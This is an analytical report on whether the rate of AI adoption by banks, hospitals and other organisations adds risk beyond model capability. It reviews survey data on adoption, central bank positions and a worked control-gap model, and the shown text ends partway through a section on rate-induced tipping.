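# Should the pace of AI integration be treated as a risk variable separate from capability?

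## What the pace of AI integration means

The pace of AI integration is the rate at which organisations adopt artificial intelligence in their work and come to depend on it. Most assessments of AI risk start with whether a model can do something dangerous, such as write malicious software or help someone make a pathogen. A smaller body of work, much of it from central banks, covers the institutions that adopt the models. Few people have directly asked whether the rate of adoption itself adds risk.

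Suppose 60 per cent of a country's banks end up using the same language model to assess loan applications. They could reach that share in one year or in four. The faster pace would give the banks and their supervisors less time to learn the model's faults before most lending relied on it. If the faster rollout is more dangerous, neither testing the model nor counting the banks that use it at the end would reveal the added risk.

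### Pace, and what it is easily confused with

Capability is what a model can do when tested, regardless of who later uses it or how widely. For the lending model, it might be how well it predicts which borrowers will default. The adoption level is the share of institutions, tasks or working hours that use AI at a given time. Depth of integration is how much a process depends on AI and how much authority the AI has in it. A bank where the model drafts notes for a loan officer and a bank where it approves loans without human review count equally towards the adoption level, but the second has integrated AI far more deeply. A whole economy can also have wide adoption with little depth. Economists who briefed the Federal Reserve's Kevin Warsh in November 2026 described AI use as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*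 (2026).

Pace is the rate at which level and depth rise, per month or per year. A sector can integrate AI quickly through depth alone, while its adoption curve stays flat. This would happen if no new bank took up the lending model, but every bank that already had it went from using it to draft notes to letting it approve loans automatically within six months.

Speed of operation is how fast a system acts once it is running. People confuse it with pace because the word "speed" covers both. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that AI is "reshaping finance at speed", which concerns pace. She then said she expected a financial system that "operates more autonomously, at scale and speed", which concerns how quickly software trades and pays. The two can easily differ. A trading firm may have spent ten years introducing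 an algorithm that reacts in a fraction of a second. Another firm may take only one quarter to give all its staff a chat assistant, which does nothing until somebody types.

Speed of operation and pace of adoption also have different remedies. Breeden raises the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This would address how fast the models operate, but not how many firms install them in a given year. A deployment rate limit would address the latter by capping how much the use of a technology may grow in a given period.

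Capability itself is also improving faster. Breeden notes that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Better models give firms a reason to adopt AI, but they don't determine when firms do so. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) attributes the pace and scale of adoption to technical developments, commercial incentives and appetite for risk, with regulation also playing a part. The economists who spoke to Warsh went further, saying that firms, not the technology, set the pace. If they are right, the pace of integration can change while capability stays the same. It must be able to do so to count as a separate variable, but that alone wouldn't make it a risk.

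### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study disasters and climate change have a standard way of taking a risk apart. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a United Nations explainer, gives it as a formula:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Climate-ADAPT, the European Union's site on adapting to climate change, uses drought to illustrate risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is how often droughts come and how severe they are. Exposure is the farmland in their path. Vulnerability is how badly that land suffers, which depends on how well the crops resist drought and whether there is irrigation. Because the factors are multiplied, there is no risk if any of them is zero, as when a severe drought hits a desert with no farmland.

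For AI, capability mainly changes the hazard, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws unaided can do damage that a weaker one cannot. How widely and deeply AI is adopted changes the exposure. If pace matters, it probably affects vulnerability, because fast uptake leaves institutions less time to adjust.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm along a chain: developers create a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Adaptation, the paper's term for adjustment, is whatever reduces the expected damage from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. It therefore works on the later links, such as through anti-phishing training or repair plans for power grids. Societies usually adapt. The paper cites the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions and of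 smoking in the United Kingdom, and it credits part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to deliberate measures such as speed limits.

A hypothetical example shows how pace could affect risk. Suppose supervisors can check the AI lending models of 15 banks a year. If 60 banks adopt such models evenly over four years, supervisors keep up. If all 60 adopt within one year, 45 banks are using unchecked models at the end of that year, and the backlog does not clear until the end of year four. Those 45 banks make up the control gap, which is the AI use for which testing, supervision and fallbacks are not yet in place. This assumes that supervisors cannot work faster. If they could hire staff or automate their checks as adoption grew, much of the gap would disappear.

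Fast uptake can also lower vulnerability. Bernardi and colleagues count AI-enhanced cyber defence as a form of adaptation, and a bank that delays installing it stays exposed for longer. People learn some things only after something has gone wrong, so early and heavy use may help them learn sooner. Faster integration could therefore raise or lower vulnerability, depending on which AI applications are spreading and who is monitoring them.

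*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), which gives guidance for the United Nations climate panel's reports, stresses that hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each change over time. Anyone who holds one of them constant should say so, because even the direction in which risk is moving may depend on it. An assessment of AI risk based only on capability tests holds exposure and vulnerability constant, usually without saying so. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that testing a model before release has limited power to predict risk, because so much depends on where and how people deploy it. It proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term, and tries them out on Australia. The paper acknowledges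 that these indicators give only a snapshot and suggests adding data over time. On a single date, a country that integrated AI in one year could receive the same score as one that took four years.

The scheme fits AI badly in one respect, because exposure to AI can increase the hazard. When many trading firms adopt models that react alike, for example, their combined selling may itself be the shock. Hazard and exposure stay reasonably separate in the climate case, since planting more wheat does not cause a drought.

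### Three versions of the claim

The claim that pace is a risk variable separate from capability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

1. The multiplier claim: pace multiplies risks that capability creates. A dangerous model is more dangerous if it arrives everywhere at once.
2. The separate-cause claim: pace creates risk even when capability is fixed. A modest model that never improves could still bring trouble if institutions came to rely on it before they had fallbacks.
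3. The policy claim: pace deserves its own measurement and its own policy, whatever its causal role.

A toy equation helps to keep the two causal claims apart. At a given adoption level, let C be capability, P the pace at which adoption got there, and R the risk:

R = aC(1 + mP) + sP

Here a, m and s are constants. The multiplier claim is that m is greater than zero, and the separate-cause claim is that s is greater than zero. The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. In the example of the 100 banks, pace has no effect until it passes 15 banks a year, and then it has a considerable effect.

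To support the multiplier claim, a researcher would need to compare fast and slow adopters at the same adoption level, across models of differing capability. The gap in harm between fast and slow adopters should widen as the models become more capable and nearly vanish for a model that can do little damage. If pace is a separate cause of harm, the gap should persist even with a weak model, or with a single model that doesn't change.

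Both comparisons can mislead because faster adoption also means more total use. Over four years, the 100 banks in the one-year country accumulate 210 bank-years of AI use, and those in the four-year country only 120. The fast country would therefore see 75 per cent more incidents even if pace had no effect. A raw tally of failures during a rapid rollout shows very little about the effect of pace, so a fair comparison counts incidents per bank-year of use.

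The policy claim needs different evidence, showing either that tracking pace gives a warning that capability tests and adoption levels do not, or that governments can control pace. One argument for the claim starts from the falling cost of building models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more developers can afford a given capability, restricting who builds it gets harder, and a regulator might turn to regulating how fast hospitals or banks adopt it. But Bernardi and colleagues expect falling costs to weaken controls on diffusion too, so their argument favours adaptation over either kind of limit. A rule that binds hospitals or banks might hold up better than one that binds developers, but this would have to be shown case by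 case.

### Why central banks came to the question early

Systemic risk is the risk that many institutions fail, or stop providing vital services, together. The concept comes from banking. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace it from studies of the 1930s bank runs, through a 1990 report that brought it into policy, to the European Union law that followed the 2008 crisis. Throughout that history, the concern was much more with how failures spread than with the properties of any single bank.

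Ordinary supervision focuses on whether each firm is sound, while macroprudential policy focuses on the whole financial system. The Bank of England explains that firms that manage their own risks well can still cause trouble collectively, because no firm has the information or the incentive to consider how its choices affect the system. Each of the 60 banks in the example acts sensibly if it tests the lending model and finds the error rate tolerable. But if the errors all fall on the same kind of borrower, all 60 banks will have the same kind of bad loans. The Bank of England compares this sort of scenario with 2008, when collective mispricing of risk partly fuelled a debt bubble.

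Central banks already had a legal duty to look beyond individual firms, and a recent disaster had reminded them of it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, first surveyed the use of machine learning in finance in 2019, and the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on the fourth such survey. A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI, but Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In November 2026 the European Central Bank published a study by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. Eight days later the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that developments in AI were deepening the connections across finance through common technologies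 and providers.

Early work on AI adoption did not necessarily examine its pace. Breeden names four channels that will shape the transition: the capability of AI, the computing capacity to run it, its diffusion, and the debt and equity that pay for it. By diffusion she means where adoption occurs, across sectors and tasks. In its 2025 analysis, the Bank says that rapid change in the technology could bring equally rapid shifts in the risks to markets, and gives this as a reason to monitor those risks closely. This is a judgement about what might happen, and it covers only finance.

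The European Union's AI Act borrowed the term "systemic risk" and attached it largely to capability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that a small model deep inside critical infrastructure can fall below this threshold, while a huge model that few institutions rely on can exceed it. They are surely right that a definition built on single models discards most of what finance learned about interaction. But their objection concerns how deeply and widely a model is integrated, regardless of how quickly that happened, so it would apply equally to a small model that took twenty years to work its way into the power grid.

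### Effects that testing a model cannot reveal

In the paper *Position* (June 2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI make the most general argument for looking beyond the model. Developers try to find out what a model can do before release and design their safeguards accordingly. Goemans and colleagues argue that this works less well as more of the improvement comes from "non-model gains", which are capability gains that don't come from advances in the underlying model.

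An AI system in use can already be more capable than the model its developer tested, for at least three reasons. Users can let the model use more computing power while it works on a problem, and with one such technique a small open model performed about as well as larger reasoning models. Engineers can build a system around the model, as Google did with Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. An organisation can also combine the model with something its developer never had, such as classified data.

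Diffusion appears in a separate list of effects that may become prominent later. Goemans and colleagues write that wide deployment can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from the model. Their first example is monoculture, where a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in one of them is suddenly everywhere. Their second is cascading failure, where AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets trigger one another's mistakes. Here again, exposure adds to the hazard. A developer could test the lending model perfectly and still not learn what 60 banks will do with it in a recession, because what each bank does depends on the others.

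Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, since most of the impressive systems run on frontier or near-frontier models. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results even if the maximum capability doesn't rise. That is a fair answer for the misuse of software tools or classified data. It has little relevance to diffusion, where the concern is many ordinary users, even if none of them intends harm. The diffusion argument therefore depends on its two examples, and the paper includes no measurements for either.

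Both examples, even if sound, concern how widely AI has spread rather than how fast. They would add a term for the adoption level to the toy equation and leave m and s unchanged. A conclusion about pace needs the further premise that a sector that had adopted the same model slowly would have found the flaw, kept an alternative or chosen more varied suppliers along the way. That is plausible, but it is the point in dispute, and testing it would take data on the effects of diffusion over time. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet establish even a present-day baseline for those effects.

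## How fast AI is being integrated, and how well this is measured

Estimates of how many businesses used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The surveys cover different kinds of firms and use different definitions of AI use. To measure pace, researchers have to ask the same kind of respondent the same question for years, and few have done so. The best series are American, and they all show that the use of AI at work has grown a good deal since 2023, but not how quickly it was still growing by the autumn of 2026.

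### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent official survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes three wordings of the survey's AI question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", which includes firms that use AI only for marketing or accounting. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

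*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured with the first wording, rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The share jumped to about 18 per cent within weeks of the change to the second wording, mostly because the new question was broader. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles figures from the Bureau's releases, shows a further rise from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. The change to "Super Intelligence" has made no obvious difference so far, as the first readings after it were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

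Growth in AI adoption slowed in proportional terms but sped up in percentage points. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, which implies a doubling every 16 months. The later series implies a doubling every 21 months. The share rose by about four percentage points in that earlier year and by more than seven in under eleven months of the later series, though the later series' broader question accounts for some of the difference. The percentage-point increase matters more to a supervisor who can check only a fixed number of firms a year, because it shows how many new users arrive.

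A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* corrects for this using an AI supplement to the Census survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI was 50 to 60 per cent. But 57 per cent of all adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

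Surveys of managers give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several estimates. The consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but 36 per cent worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which runs a platform for business spending, found that 55.9 per cent of the US businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only businesses whose transactions Ramp can see. Benaich points out that payment data also miss free tools and include subscriptions that staff hardly use.

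Firms that say they use AI may use it little and see little effect from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the best of the executive surveys, covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

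*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers' and firms' reports of AI use in Europe. A 2024 survey asked workers whether they used AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". Across 303 combinations of industry and country, their answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of enterprises using AI. Workers and firms therefore appear to agree about where AI use is concentrated, but a survey from one year can't show whether the two measures rise at the same rate.

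The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which makes the survey one of the few sources of advance warning. The forecasts were poor at first. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share of users would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 per cent. By the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 per cent were, according to TechInformed's report on a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. However, firms have had a fairly steady trend to extrapolate, and nobody knows how well they would foresee a sudden jump.

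### Counting workers and hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure use by individuals. They run an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, designed to be nationally representative, and ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, so the question is narrower than the Census Bureau's, which also covers tools such as voice recognition. Even so, the share answering yes is much higher. In their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, it rose from 33.3 per cent of workers in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

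Part of the difference is arithmetic, since large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. Some of it probably comes from who answers each survey. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user in the workers' survey, but the manager answering for the firm may not know about it or think it worth reporting.

The same survey estimates the share of all working hours in which people use generative AI. This share rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 (FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*) to 6.3 per cent in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The range "4.1 to 6.3 per cent" therefore reflects growth over time, not a margin of error. At that rate the share doubles in about 29 months.

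Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which displays the three economists' results, puts the share of workers using generative AI in August 2026 at 40.5 per cent, nearly five points down from May. The share of working hours spent using it fell to 5.3 per cent. With August as the end point, the hours share doubles in about 57 months, which is half the pace estimated without the new quarter of data.

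This dip is hard to interpret. The tracker combines nine surveys with over 40,000 respondents in total, or roughly 4,500 each, and with samples of that size chance alone would seldom move the workers' figure by five points. But online surveys have other sources of error, and the series had dipped once before, in late 2024. The annual rise for 2025–26 is ten points if measured from one second quarter to the next, but three points if measured from August to August.

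An earlier case gives reason for caution. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart, based on Census data, titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison redrew it a year later. Under the broader question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI had risen from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October. We can't tell whether the original measure recovered, because the Census Bureau stopped asking the narrower question two months after Apollo's chart appeared.

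Another poll, however, suggests that AI use grew in the summer of 2026. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that the share of American adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. This poll covers use for any purpose, so both results could be right if people used AI more at home while its use at work paused. One of the polls could also be inaccurate.

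The workers' survey and the firms' survey give similar pictures of how deeply AI is used. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call current adoption "widespread but shallow", which is close to what economists told the Federal Reserve's Kevin Warsh. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, published under the same title (2026), in more than 80 per cent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least half of workers use it in only 40 per cent of occupations, and that level of use is found in fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks.

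### What the AI companies' own records add

AI companies can see what people type, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted samples of conversations with their products by work task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared the results with their own survey, which showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones involved generative AI. No two of the four datasets had a correlation above 0.4, so the companies' records differ from one another as well as from the survey.

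Much of the problem seems to come from how conversations are sorted into tasks. The list of tasks comes from a US government database that describes each task as part of an occupation, but the companies usually don't know a user's occupation. They may therefore classify both a lawyer revising a contract and an engineer revising a report under "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15 per cent of OpenAI's conversations were classified under that task, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that include it. The ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61 per cent of use in the companies' data and 22 per cent in the survey.

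Company records are also a weak measure of pace because a company can count its own conversations but can't tell what share of a country's workers or firms they represent, and its count may rise because customers have left a rival. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that the main AI services keep only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching increases when a company releases a major model. Payments capture only a small part of personal use. About 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for a major service in April 2026, whereas the tracker put the share of working-age adults using generative AI at 60.8 per cent in August.

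Company records are still better than the surveys for learning what happens inside a conversation, such as whether a user asks for advice or hands over the whole job. These details help show how deeply AI is integrated, which the surveys measure badly.

### Adoption beside capability

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks capability by "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it 50% of the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares this with the doubling times implied by the adoption figures.

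| Quantity | Source | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Allen | Up 68% in the year to September 2025 | 16 months |
| US firms using AI in any function | Kent Applied | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 21 months |
| US workers using generative AI | Bick and colleagues | 33.3% to 45.2%, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | About 4 years |
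| US working hours with generative AI | FRED Blog | 4.1% to 6.3%, late 2024 to May 2026 | 29 months |
| US adults using AI at least six days a week | Edelman | 8% to 19%, March to August 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Time horizon of AI models | METR | Reported November 2026 | 3.6 months |

By these figures, capability, measured by time horizon, is doubling about eight times as fast as the share of working hours spent using AI. That share takes 29 months to double, and in that time the time horizon would grow more than 250-fold. Near-daily use is the only adoption measure growing at a comparable pace, and that pace cannot last, because every adult in the country would be a near-daily user within about a year.

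The difference in growth rates doesn't show that adoption is independent of capability, because two quantities can grow at very different rates even if one completely determines the other. If the share of working hours rose by 9 per cent every time the time horizon doubled, and for no other reason, the two series would look just as they do now. Better evidence that adoption can vary while capability stays the same comes from people who have access to the same models but use them differently. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that, in most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who perform them use AI, so adoption differs greatly among people doing very similar work. This is evidence about the level of adoption rather than its pace. To show that pace can also vary while capability is fixed, researchers would need to follow several groups with the same models over time.

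The two measures also use different units. A share of working hours can't exceed 100 per cent, so from 6.3 per cent it can double fewer than four more times, while the time horizon has no upper limit. METR also tests strong models on chosen tasks, whereas the survey covers whatever tools ordinary employees have.

The hours measure could also miss the kind of integration that matters most for risk. METR reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. An employee might spend five minutes setting such a model to work and leave it running all day, and the survey would record at most those five minutes. If firms move from chat assistants to unsupervised agents, the depth of integration could increase sharply while the share of hours stays flat or falls.

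To assess the control gap, it is more useful to compare the pace of integration with the rate at which firms and supervisors can test systems, oversee them and prepare fallbacks. Surveys of the maturity of firms' AI governance give only a rough idea of that rate.

### The personal computer and the internet

Comparing AI's spread with that of earlier technologies requires a common measure. The usual one is the share of people who use the technology at all, counted from the launch of its first mass-market product. On this measure AI has spread quickly. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024), reporting the first results from Bick, Blandin and Deming, wrote that 39.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer after three.

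Generative AI's lead over the personal computer emerged later at work. The tracker now shows generative AI reaching about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time PCs took, but as late as October 2025 the same economists described adoption at work as about as fast as the PC's. These statements can both be true if PCs spread quickly to the first workers who had a use for them and then slowed down, while AI did not. The August 2026 figure of 40.5 per cent is back below the 44 per cent used for the comparison, so the lead may shrink if that figure is right.

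AI spread faster than personal computers partly because most office workers already had a computer with an internet connection when ChatGPT arrived, whereas employers had to buy personal computers and train people to use them. The comparison also treats someone who opens a chatbot once a month like someone who sat at a computer all day. It shows that people took up AI unusually fast, but not whether organisations have come to depend on it any faster than they did on computers.

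### What financial authorities can see

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 on how they monitor AI adoption in finance and received 28 responses. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Board's report, describes this monitoring as still at an early stage. A large majority of respondents collect some data on adoption, usually through voluntary surveys of firms, and they define AI in different ways. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none collects it more often.

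The Board proposes direct indicators, and proxies for when direct data are too hard to get. To measure adoption directly, an authority could keep an inventory of AI uses, broken down by activity, type of AI and importance to the firm, or track the share of institutions using AI for each purpose. The Board also suggests recording how far firms let AI systems make decisions automatically, which comes closest to what this report calls depth. Proxies include patent applications, job advertisements and spending on technology.

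Proxies can mislead badly about the pace of integration. Among the largest US banks, AI patents grew steadily as a share of all patent applications for much of a decade, then levelled off in the three years before the Board reported, while generative AI was spreading. Banks mostly adopt generative AI by using models that other companies have trained, which does not show up in the banks' own patents. Even the Census survey, which the Board praises for its frequency, covers the largest financial institutions unevenly.

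The biggest measurement gap concerns market correlations, the risk that AI leads many firms to buy or sell at once. The Board says that no direct indicators of this currently exist, such as measures of how AI models interact or results from stress tests. It suggests instead counting how many institutions use each widely used model, looking for statistical links between AI adoption and price movements, and finding out how autonomously trading systems operate. It adds that there is still little evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets, but this is only mildly reassuring because so few authorities collect the data.

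Nearly all of the proposed indicators describe a level or a depth at one date, so an authority can learn the pace only by collecting them repeatedly. The Board warns that snapshots "could quickly become outdated". Its closest proposal to a measure of the control gap is for supervisors to count the weaknesses they find in firms' management of AI models and track the trend. A rising count could mean worse controls or just more inspections.

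### The Bank of England and the charge of "wait and see"

In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to deploy more AI. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

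The House of Commons Treasury Committee made the "wait and see" criticism, and its requests included AI-specific stress tests run by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Breeden replied in a letter sent on the day the Financial Policy Committee published its assessment. She listed the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk, roundtables with firms, a consortium of public and private experts, and the survey of AI use that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority run every two years. She partly met the request for stress tests, saying the Bank was preparing scenarios for the economic effects of AI and working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd.

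The letter shows that the Bank has been active, but most of the work it lists is research, guidance and conversation, and Breeden says the Bank will act "when justified". The two sides disagree about whether the evidence that would justify action will arrive in time, and the Bank's own forecast of a potentially rapid rise makes its position harder to defend. If 60 banks adopted the same lending model within twelve months, as in the earlier example, the whole rollout could fall between two editions of a survey held every two years. The Bank might learn of it sooner through its supervisors, who talk to the large banks all the time and list AI among their priorities for 2026. It is hard for outsiders to judge how quickly those conversations would reveal a change across the whole sector.

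The Bank's November warning about common technologies and providers suggests growing concern since April, but it gives no estimate of how fast firms' dependence on them is increasing.

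## Why the rate of adoption can matter apart from its level

Adoption surveys count the institutions that use AI, but rarely how many of them have tested it, supervise it and could operate without it. The surveys therefore can't show whether controls are keeping up with adoption. Until someone collects that data, a worked example with invented numbers is the clearest way to see how pace could matter.

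### The control gap in numbers

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that AI use rises from 0 to 60 per cent of institutions. This takes 12 months on the fast path, at 5 percentage points a month, and 48 months on the slow path, at 1.25 points a month. Institutions on both paths use the same model, which never improves.

The control gap here is a percentage of all institutions. A gap of one percentage point that lasts one month equals one point-month of uncontrolled use.

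In Case A, controls close 10 per cent of the gap each month, so more institutions get their controls when the backlog is larger:

Monthly change in gap = new adoption − 0.1 × gap

The gap peaks at about 35 points on the fast path, at the end of the first year. It levels off at about 12 points on the slow path, because a gap of 12.5 points would shrink by 1.25 points a month, as fast as new users arrive. But the gap summed over time is 600 point-months on both paths, because the average institution waits ten months for its controls however quickly the others adopt, and 60 points times ten months is 600.

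If every uncontrolled institution does the same harm each month, pace affects when the harm in Case A happens but not the total. A researcher who stopped counting at month 48 would miss this, because the fast path would have reached 590 of its 600 point-months by then and the slow path only 476.

The fast path does more total harm than the slow one only if harm grows more than in proportion to the gap. This could happen in health care, where nearby hospitals can take the patients if one hospital's system fails, but not if a third of all hospitals fail in the same week. If harm rises with the square of the gap, the fast path does about 2.1 times as much harm as the slow one. Harm could also rise less than in proportion to the gap, for example if criminals can attack only a few institutions at a time, however many are vulnerable. The slow path would then do more harm, because it leaves some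 institutions vulnerable for longer.

In Case B, institutions can add controls for at most 1.5 points a month, however large the backlog. On the fast path, adoption grows 3.5 points a month faster than controls, so the gap reaches 42 points after a year and takes another 28 months to close. Over the whole period, the gap adds up to 840 point-months. The slow path has no gap because adoption grows by only 1.25 points a month, which is below the limit. Pace therefore changes total harm in this case even if harm is proportional to the gap. The earlier example of supervisors who could check only 15 banks a year also assumed a limit of this kind.

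| | Fast path (12 months) | Slow path (48 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: peak gap | About 35 points | About 12 points |
| Case A: gap summed over time | 600 point-months | 600 point-months |
| Case B: peak gap | 42 points | None |
| Case B: gap summed over time | 840 point-months | None |
| Total AI use in the first 48 months | 2,520 point-months | 1,440 point-months |

The slow path forgoes 1,080 point-months of AI use over the 48 months. In Case A with proportional harm, this achieves nothing except delay. In Case B it prevents a gap, but so would adoption at 1.5 points a month, which would take 40 months and forgo only 840 point-months.

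That figure matches the fast path's uncontrolled use because controls spread at 1.5 points a month in either case, so the fast path adds only 840 point-months of use without controls. Slowing down to the limit is therefore worthwhile only if uncontrolled use does more harm than good. It may well not for a tool that tidies up emails, but it could for one that approves loans. Economists have modelled the harder problem of choosing the best speed when nobody knows the harm in advance.

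Capability is the same on both paths, so any difference in harm comes from pace. Such a difference would support the claim that pace is a separate cause of harm if even a weak model does damage when nobody checks it, or the claim that pace multiplies the harm from capability if only a powerful model does.

### Whether controls can keep up

A lot therefore depends on whether the supply of controls has a fixed limit or grows with the backlog. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) gives a reason to expect a limit in government. Staff can start using AI tools immediately, while rule changes must wait for legislative cycles. The paper calls this "speed asymmetry" and describes sensitive government data entering outside AI platforms before any mechanism existed to prevent it. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a conceptual model and doesn't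 quantify the limit.

Governments could also tie controls to adoption. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, proposes rules that adjust when deployment passes a set threshold. If these rules worked, they would move a sector from Case B towards Case A. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence about the deployment of such machines is still limited.

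Another option is to build the controls first. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI and cyber risk, finds that investing in governance before capabilities advance widens the range of productive deployment. It treats caps on deployment as a fallback. In Case B, a 28-month head start on controls would remove the fast path's gap. This counts somewhat against treating pace as a separate variable, because the gap depends on adoption relative to controls, and a government can change either.

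The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) provides a rare measurement of controls alongside adoption. It covers predictive AI, which forecasts things such as which patients are likely to return to hospital. About 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82 per cent had checked it for accuracy, 74 per cent had checked it for bias and 79 per cent monitored it after installation. Hospitals using it without monitoring therefore made up roughly 15 per cent of all hospitals. That figure measures the gap for one kind of control, but a single year's figure can't distinguish Case A from Case B. To do that, researchers would have to see whether more hospitals add monitoring each month when the backlog is larger.

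### Rate-induced tipping

In both cases the gap eventually closes and the institutions recover. Some systems don't recover once they fall too far behind, and mathematicians have a theory of how this happens.

People usually think of a tipping point as a level, such as a temperature above which an ice sheet collapses. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, analysed a kind that depends on speed instead. A system may be stable at every fixed setting of some outside condition and still fail if that condition changes too fast. They call this rate-dependent tipping, and later papers call it rate-induced tipping. One of their examples is a single equation:

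dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

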